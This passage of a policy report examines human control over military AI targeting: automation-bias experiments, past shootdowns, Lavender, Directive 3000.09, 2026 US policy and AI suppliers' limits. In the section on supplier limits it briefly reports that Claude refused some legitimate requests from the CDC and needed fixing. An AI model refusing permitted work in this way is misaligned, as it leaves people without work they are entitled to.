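In some experiments people deferred to machines far more. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in a first experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in a second with 423, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

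Dobos and colleagues tested whether labels like those that image-recognition software produces affect decisions to shoot. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers had warned participants that labels might be inaccurate.

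The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Australian cadets could check for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. Officers who review targets at a headquarters are often closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because they judge from a file and not from the scene.

The experiment closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar who helped to run the experiment, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to die. This difference disappeared when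 the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias, which is serious evidence against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But the experiment compared trust in a machine with trust in human analysts, and an officer who trusts the machine less could still approve too many of its targets. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

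None of these experiments tested people who did hundreds of reviews a day for weeks, using a system that is usually right, under a commander who wants more targets. They show how people respond to an unfamiliar adviser, and that response may change with habit. Research outside the military gives some reason for optimism about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent when specialists did tasks that resembled their real work, though they presumably had enough time to do them.

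### Too many targets for the reviewers

Suppose twenty reviewers each work ten hours a day, or 12,000 minutes in total. The software they check is wrong in 10% of its recommendations, and it produces 600 targets a day at first and 6,000 after an upgrade. The upgrade cuts the time for each target from 20 minutes to two, and the share of errors the reviewers catch falls from 80% to 20%. These figures are invented, and no army publishes real ones.

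| | 600 targets a day | 6,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each target | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 600 |
| Errors caught | 48 (80%) | 120 (20%) |
| Errors that pass | 12 | 480 |

The number of targets rises tenfold, but the number of errors the reviewers miss rises fortyfold, from 12 to 480 a day. If they had still caught 80% of errors, they would have missed only 120. They miss the other 360 because they are rushed. Yet the reviewers now stop 120 bad strikes a day instead of 48, so their commander could truthfully report that human review prevents more mistakes than before, even though the share of errors caught has fallen to 20%.

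Hiring another 180 reviewers would restore the 20 minutes for each target, but they would still miss 120 errors. To get back to 12, the army could improve the software until only 0.25% of its recommendations were wrong, assuming that the reviewers still caught a fifth of the errors. Or it could keep the original twenty reviewers and discard 5,400 of the targets, giving up only the strikes on those targets.

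Armies usually adopt these systems to save staff, so they are unlikely to hire the extra reviewers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with twenty people. The original cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of their work was presumably routine, but the cell also had many people who might notice something odd about a target.

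### Losing the skill and the evidence to refuse

Reviewers can also become less skilled because the software does the work that used to train them. An analyst who has spent years identifying vehicles in aerial images can tell a missile launcher from a crane. A new analyst who only confirms the software's labels may never learn to do this, and will have less basis for questioning those labels.

Some philosophers extend this worry from technical to moral skill. Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for what happens when people stop making hard ethical decisions and become worse at making them. The idea is plausible, but direct evidence from soldiers is scarce, and the cadets in these experiments were too early in their careers to have lost a skill through years of reliance on AI. Armies could test for moral deskilling by having reviewers judge some targets without the software and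 checking whether their accuracy declines from year to year.

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time needs evidence beyond the data the software used to check its recommendation. Suppose the software identifies a man as a fighter because his phone was often near those of known fighters. The reviewer looks up the phone's location history, and it matches. But the man bought the phone second-hand last month, and nothing in the file shows this. The reviewer has confirmed that the software read its data correctly, but not that the man is a fighter. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues more generally that oversight may be illusory if the human relies on the same inputs as the machine.

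The problem is harder if nobody can say how the software weighed those inputs. Engineers try to solve this with "explainable AI", which shows users some of the reasons for a recommendation. In the Israeli experiment, such features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the phone example, an explanation that listed the matching locations would make the mistake more convincing. A second source, such as an informant or a camera, would help the reviewer more than a better explanation of the first.

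### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

Air defence crews have worked with automated systems for decades, and two of their worst failures had opposite causes. In the first, the computer's data were correct, but the crew misread them.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Its data tapes show an airliner climbing steadily while continuously transmitting a civilian identification code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. But crew members in the ship's combat centre reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and came to believe that the aircraft was descending towards them at fighter speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered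 two missiles fired when it was nine miles away, and all 290 people on board died. Another American warship, the *Sides*, had identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds earlier.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*). Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers and his crew had acted under severe stress. The Pentagon cleared them, although the report faulted one officer for passing information to the captain without adequately verifying it. The investigation also led to an administrative censure, which the defence secretary ordered withdrawn. The investigators rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had shot the airliner down deliberately. In 1996 the US government agreed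 to pay $62 million to the victims' families.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The 1988 reports support a narrower claim, that frightened people misread correct measurements. They don't describe the crew overruling a correct identification. The difference matters because a clearer display would address misreading, but a crew that distrusts a good system needs to learn when to trust it.

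### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people let the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, fire after its software had wrongly classified objects on radar. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had apparently failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

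Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot missile system's accidents in Iraq as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated decision aid and continued because units habitually left the system on its automatic settings. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended more human involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. The automatic settings made sense against the heavy missile attack the Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq its operators faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

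A human was present in all three shootdowns but did not prevent the mistake in any of them. An instruction to be sceptical of the machine would have helped the Patriot crews, who needed to trust their data less, but might have done nothing for the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to trust theirs more. The operators had minutes at most to decide, and no quick way to find out whether their data was reliable.

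### Lavender

The most disputed recent case involves a decision-support system. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system, called Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The officers said that the army had checked a sample, found Lavender right about 90% of the time and then allowed wide use of its lists. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazine also reported that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant, and often bombed such men in their homes.

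The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, likewise presents it as a founding principle of the Israeli forces that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

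A commander can have final authority even if the review takes only 20 seconds, so the principle does not by itself refute the magazine's report. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the 20-second claim is probably wrong. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

If that is right, people exercised control mainly by setting a threshold. Suppose a system scores every man in a district from 0 to 1 by how closely he resembles a known fighter. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 might add thousands of names in an afternoon. That is a human decision, and the commander who makes it should answer for it, but he or she knows nothing about the people it adds. Any judgment about them as individuals still depends on the review that follows.

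No public investigation has established how long those reviews took, and the system's records remain secret. Militaries have continued to use such software despite the controversy. Shereshevsky notes reports that AI decision-support systems were central to the American and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026.

### How practice lowers the standard

If brief reviews become normal, they may also come to seem adequate. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), political scientist Ingvild Bode argues that this has been happening for decades. Bode distinguishes norms that states write down from social norms, which are unspoken understandings of what is appropriate. States have agreed in many documents that humans should keep control of force, but not on how much control is enough, so armies settle that question by default through their everyday practice.

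Air defence is Bode's main example. From the 1960s, navies worried that people could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so engineers automated more of the work. Guns such as the American Phalanx, which entered service in the late 1970s, can track and engage targets automatically. By one estimate, 89 states now operate some type of air defence system. The operators became supervisors, with too little to do for long periods and then far too much. They may not understand how the system classifies targets, and they often have only seconds to authorise or stop an attack. States came to treat those few seconds of supervision as enough by buying the systems and continuing to use them after accidents such as those of 1988 and 2003, without any debate about whether this was an acceptable form of human control.

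Bode sees the same pattern in loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Many appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval. STM had advertised an autonomous mode for its Kargu-2, the Turkish drone in the UN experts' report on Libya. After the report, the company said an operator fully controls the drone's missions. With decision-support systems, the pattern also appears at earlier stages of targeting, where a person may shape or accept a machine's work at many points.

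There are good objections to this argument. An army can let a gun fire automatically at incoming missiles without accepting automatic attacks on people, and most officers would see the difference. States may also tolerate a practice without thinking it right. The Defense Science Board's recommendations show that an accident can lead people to question the standard openly. Bode's evidence is stronger on how operators' role shrank than on what governments came to believe about it.

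Still, the argument explains how control can decline while every state continues to endorse it, something the wording of official policies does not explain. As a remedy, Bode wants states to specify what each person in the process is there to achieve, such as catching the system's errors, slowing a decision down or being accountable for it. An operator with three seconds might be able to take responsibility for a decision but not to catch the system's errors, and stating this in policy would at least start the missing debate.

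### Could less human involvement protect civilians?

Some people think the concern with human control is misplaced because humans are less reliable than software. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some want revenge. In the Israeli experiment, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the results under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper. Software has no such feelings, and optimists also expect it to distinguish fighters from civilians more accurately than humans do.

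*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps both hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches the launch and remains responsible. Kahn concludes that putting a human in front of a machine can give a false sense of security, and that good training, testing and procedures matter more.

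The *Vincennes* case supports part of this view, since 290 people would probably have lived if the crew had acted on what their computers recorded. But an automatic system with strict rules for protecting the ship might also have fired. The aircraft had left an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was approaching a warship during a battle and, according to the US government, did not answer repeated radio warnings. In the Patriot cases, a machine made the same kind of mistake, even though machines do not feel fear or fatigue.

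A carrier launch also differs from targeting in a way that weakens the comparison. Engineers know the physics of a launch, can repeat it thousands of times and find out at once whether it worked. In targeting, the enemy tries to deceive the software, and an army may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter. Without that feedback it is difficult to establish that the machine errs less than people do. Machine errors also tend to repeat. If a model mistakes crop sprayers for drone launchers, it will do so in every village, whereas twenty tired reviewers will make different mistakes. (Engineers can, however, correct a model everywhere at once, and tiredness comes back every night.)

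Even a more accurate machine could increase total civilian harm. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky fears that AI will remove this restraint. In his illustration, human analysts might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, and an AI system fifty in a day. Even if each of the AI's strikes harmed only a tenth as many civilians, an army that attacked every target would do as much harm in 20 days as it previously did in a year. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and that an army in a bitter urban war might cause great destruction without AI.

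The evidence for machine accuracy supports software that can stop an attack more strongly than software that can start one. On the *Vincennes*, a program that compared the crew's reports with the radar data could have warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing. In the example with 600 targets, a second check that caught half of the remaining errors would reduce them from 12 to 6, with a person still approving every strike. The check would have to use different data from that used by the system that proposed the target, or it would tend to repeat the same mistakes. Commanders would also have to accept that it would sometimes block a legitimate attack.

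## National doctrine and law

International humanitarian law limits what armed forces may attack, but it does not prescribe how they divide the work between people and software. Each state decides that in its own doctrine and legislation. The most detailed public rules are American. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision.

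### How Directive 3000.09 works

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

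Suppose the Army wants a drone to destroy missile launchers. If an analyst has spotted a convoy of three launchers and the drone goes after that convoy, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if its software does all the tracking and homing. If the drone instead searches a 20-kilometre square for anything that looks like a launcher, it is autonomous, though its hardware and much of its code could be the same.

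An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first review, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. They also check that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else end the attack or ask an operator, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. For the launcher-hunting drone, they might ask what it does when it finds a fuel tanker shaped much like a launcher.

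At the second review, officials check for evidence that tests were realistic and included enemy countermeasures, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so it does not require eliminating them.

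Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also only against equipment;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

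The exemptions cover only the senior review, so these weapons still need testing and a legal review. Developers must also document why an exemption applies.

| Example | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot locks it on to one vehicle before software takes over | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
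| Gun that fires automatically at drones attacking a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| The same gun with an automatic setting for firing at people | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Attack drone that its pilot steers to impact through a cable | Probably outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets for aircraft | Outside the directive | No |

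The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the separate sections on testing and legal review, so on paper those duties remain. Congress included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, and LawAI, a legal think tank, lists it among the act's notable AI measures.

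The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. A weapon that finds and attacks people without human approval could satisfy the directive if it passed both reviews. Officials have sometimes implied otherwise. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official's assurance that the directive keeps a human "always in the loop".

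Software updates make the rules harder to apply. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or environment "substantially differ" from what officials approved. This is easy to judge when an anti-ship missile gains a mode for attacking trucks, but much harder when engineers retrain a recognition model every few weeks. Each update may be minor, yet together they may make the tenth version behave quite differently from the first.

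### Why most decision-support systems fall outside it

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover Maven or similar targeting software. But it does cover weapons that use autonomy to identify targets, point them out to an operator or rank them. A ranking program therefore falls under the directive if it is built into a drone's own controls, but not if it runs at a headquarters, where it may influence far more strikes.

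CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it might change less than it seems to, because Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from senior review as long as an officer formally selected each target. The benefit would come from the directive's other requirements, such as realistic testing, data sources that staff can audit and training in the system's limitations, which directly affect whether an officer can judge a recommendation. The Pentagon would also need to decide where the kill chain starts, since weather forecasts and fuel records inform strikes too.

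The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply to all its AI, including decision-support systems. They require staff to understand the technology they use and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. However, the principles are much less specific than the directive, and compliance is patchy. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines. The watchdog's survey included target-recognition projects.

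### What changed in 2023, and whether anyone has used the review

The Pentagon said in 2023 that the core of the directive was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, agreed that the revision was not radical and considered it inadequate for that reason. The new text added the AI ethical principles, a working group to support the reviewers, and the rule on substantially modified weapons. It also extended the 2012 exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and bases to those that defend uncrewed vehicles.

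The Department of Defense's original directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to start selecting their own targets if they lost their communications link. The 2023 text drops this rule, a change that matters for drones in heavily jammed areas. A drone designed to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior review, but three officials can now approve what the 2012 rule prohibited.

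Critics also noticed that the definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" rather than a "human operator". This probably makes no difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

It is hard to tell how often the review has been used. In 2022, ten years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon official confirmed that no weapon had ever triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that after the 2023 update the Pentagon would not say which weapons were going through the process. It was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

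### The US push for speed in 2026

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He asked officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and he set up a board that could waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. The board might be able to waive Directive 3000.09, which is an internal requirement. The department also adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

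The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models without delay. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to remove the directive's senior review or its standard of human judgment. It calls for reliable and controllable systems and keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", so a system could qualify even if a person corrected it only after a wrong strike.

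The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would protect them if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

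The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the rule that kept a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The memorandum contains no public replacement for the rule, though there may be one in the classified annex on sensitive issues that the White House promised.

Testing may suffer more from the budget than from any change of wording. The Pentagon asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds, according to Liang. This office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major weapons and decides what further testing a fielded system needs when its software changes. The officials who conduct the senior review depend on such evidence. Suppose the office could once examine thirty programs a year in depth and can now manage ten.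 All thirty could still reach the reviewers with complete paperwork, but for twenty of them the main evidence would come from the organisations that want the weapon. (The military services run many tests themselves, so a smaller office would not mean that testing stopped.)

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is meant to bring the scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach a first operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can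 delegate existing powers if it does not.

The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not include human judgment, but this proves little, since mission statements are short and the command would still have to obey Directive 3000.09. Its "service-like authorities" are a more practical problem, because the directive generally has the military services develop and test weapons and combatant commanders use them. If one headquarters does both, people outside it may have little reason to question a weapon before it reaches the senior officials. Special Operations Command already combines these roles to some extent, and the directive gives its commander the same duties as the services. A revised directive could give the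 new command's leader those duties too.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

A directive lasts only as long as the Pentagon's leaders want it to, so some members of Congress tried to put its main requirements into law. Their vehicle was the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft whose AI provisions largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted them into the committee's text. Liang describes the main provisions:

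- **Human judgment.** Staff must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
- **Intervention.** People must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails.
- **Records.** Systems must keep a record of the data and logic behind target selection.
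- **Incidents.** A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The Pentagon could not use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also have written the directive's review process into law, but it did not try to stop autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its nuclear ban covered the launch decision but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited.

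The records and the repository would probably have changed more than the general language on judgment, which the directive already contains. Records would have given investigators the evidence to divide blame after a strike on the wrong target. The repository would have let the Navy learn from the Army's near misses before buying a similar system. Neither would have helped much if the Pentagon had classified everything, but congressional committees could still have asked for the records.

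One 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas Directive 3000.09 uses "select and engage". The difference matters because, with "or", the definition could include a drone whose pilot chose the target and let software fly the last 500 metres. That would bring much of today's drone warfare under the bill's rules and make it harder to single out weapons that select their own targets.

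The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July. Section titles published by the House Armed Services Committee show that a House subcommittee had proposed updating policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and creating a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The outcome was still undecided in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to include robust limits.

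The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but the available evidence does not establish which of the Senate's AI provisions survived in it. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, include sections on autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels and the leadership of the testing office, but none headed as a general framework for autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that the framework was dropped, because provisions on AI policy and nuclear weapons would normally appear in later titles. Myers (2026) reports in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* that the bill contains new oversight of the Iran war and of operations against drug cartels.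 Congress was therefore willing to constrain the Pentagon in some areas, but this does not show what it did about AI.

### China, Russia, Israel, Britain and NATO

Other governments have published less, and their documents differ more in what they cover than in their general commitment to human responsibility.

China set out its position in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper defines "unacceptable" weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

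Under the usual interpretation, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so the category is almost empty. Even the drones in the reported Bakhmut attack would not meet the definition, because nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that they taught themselves new abilities. They would not be acceptable either, because nobody could suspend them. Many of the weapons that states might want fall between the paper's two categories. No sensible commander would order a weapon with all five characteristics, so a ban on such weapons would not constrain China's army. The condition for acceptable weapons is much stricter, and applying it to China's own forces would rule out drones that attack after losing their link. China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that would show whether it applies this condition.

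Russia defines the weapons even more narrowly in one respect. Its papers for the same talks describe a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed system "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator. A drone that explodes on its target could count as ordnance, so the definition might exclude the type that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Russia accepts that people should control such systems but wants each state to choose the form of control. It lists operator intervention and limits on targets, time and area as possible methods. Because Russia also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, an army could follow this doctrine without changing its practices.

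Israel has not published a comparable directive. It has argued at the UN that people exercise judgment when they design, program, test and decide to use a weapon, so the weapon carries out decisions people have already made. Its military says that when it uses decision-support systems such as Lavender, analysts must verify each target independently. That rule goes further than anything in Directive 3000.09, but the procedures behind it are secret.

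Britain's rules have the widest scope. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, set requirements for AI throughout the defence ministry, including AI for decision support. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation and requires them to manage its ethical risks. A British version of Maven would therefore be subject to formal AI rules that mostly do not apply to the American original. But "context-appropriate human involvement" is as open to interpretation as the equivalent American phrase.

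NATO's 2021 strategy set six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. They cover decision support as well as weapons. Governability requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But NATO has no power to inspect or reject its members' weapons, and each ally applies its own rules. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters, which gives it a system to which it can apply the principles directly and a reason to work out in detail what they require.

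### When doctrine restrains practice

Doctrine restrains an armed force if it changes what people do. The first decade of Directive 3000.09 shows how difficult this is to establish. If no weapon triggered the senior review, the services may have avoided building autonomous weapons because they feared the process, which would make the directive a strong restraint. Or they may have found that the semi-autonomous category and the exemptions covered everything they wanted, in which case the directive only described existing plans. A list of proposals that the services had dropped or redesigned would help settle the question, but the Pentagon has not published one.

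The directive's exemption for defensive weapons seems to describe existing practice. Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries could fire automatically decades before 2012, and the drafters wrote a category that fits them. This is not necessarily a fault, because a rule that banned every ship's last defence against missiles would not have lasted. The directive may have restrained attack weapons more, since a program manager can avoid seeking six senior signatures by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets. That restraint will weaken if commanders want weapons that select their own targets enough to seek the signatures. Ukraine has reportedly tested full autonomy despite its defence ministry's ban, which suggests that such restraints can weaken quickly.

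Doctrine can also come too late to guide the units that need it. A contributor to The Cove who wrote on AI targeting drafted five sets of procedures for Australian units because the formal doctrine process had not yet produced any. Until it does, each unit will develop its own habits, and those habits may become the doctrine.

Armed forces probably follow rules most reliably when doing so takes no time in combat. Testing before deployment, limits on where a weapon can operate and automatic records of its decisions all cost money, but they do not slow an officer who has 30 seconds to respond to an attack, so a commander under pressure gains little by ignoring them. Rules about the quality of human review do slow operations, because an officer who spends ten minutes on each target approves fewer of them. None of the doctrines described here sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum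 number of targets per reviewer. An armed force could comply fully with any of them and still cut the average review from 20 minutes to two.

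## Limits set by AI companies

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which can set conditions on its use that national doctrine does not. The best evidence so far of how much a supplier can do to protect human control is a 2026 dispute between the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic tried to keep its AI model, Claude, out of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected the condition, ordered Claude removed from its systems and signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors.

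### How a supplier's limits work and fail

The simplest limit is a contract that binds the customer to a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a product. If the customer breaks the policy, the company can sue or end the contract, but violations are hard to detect when the customer runs the model on its own classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy for military use of Claude a "purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. If a unit linked Claude to software that sent coordinates straight to armed drones, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak.

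A company can also build limits into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests or by adding a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and may block them. Trained refusals stay in the model wherever it runs, so they work even on a network the company cannot see. But a request to find every truck in an aerial photograph looks the same whether an analyst will check the answer or a drone will act on it. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix this. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, includes a program that scores requests for risk, but it cannot block them and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

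Anthropic cannot tighten the limits on a model it has already delivered, or switch that model off. To impose tighter limits, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before accepting. A customer that disliked the new model's refusals could keep the old version, though it would then miss later improvements.

Finally, a company can refuse to sell. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Its withdrawal did not keep out engineers from other companies. Refusal works even less well for components that anyone can resell. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia contained an Nvidia minicomputer despite American export restrictions.

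### Google and Project Maven

Google's best-known refusal came in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees had signed a protest letter, and some had resigned. Google then pledged not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir now supplies.

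Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In April 2026, more than 600 employees urged it not to sign a classified agreement with the Pentagon, but it signed. According to Fortune (2026), Google's managers had two arguments they had lacked in 2018: competitors had already accepted similar terms, and refusing could bring serious legal and business risks.

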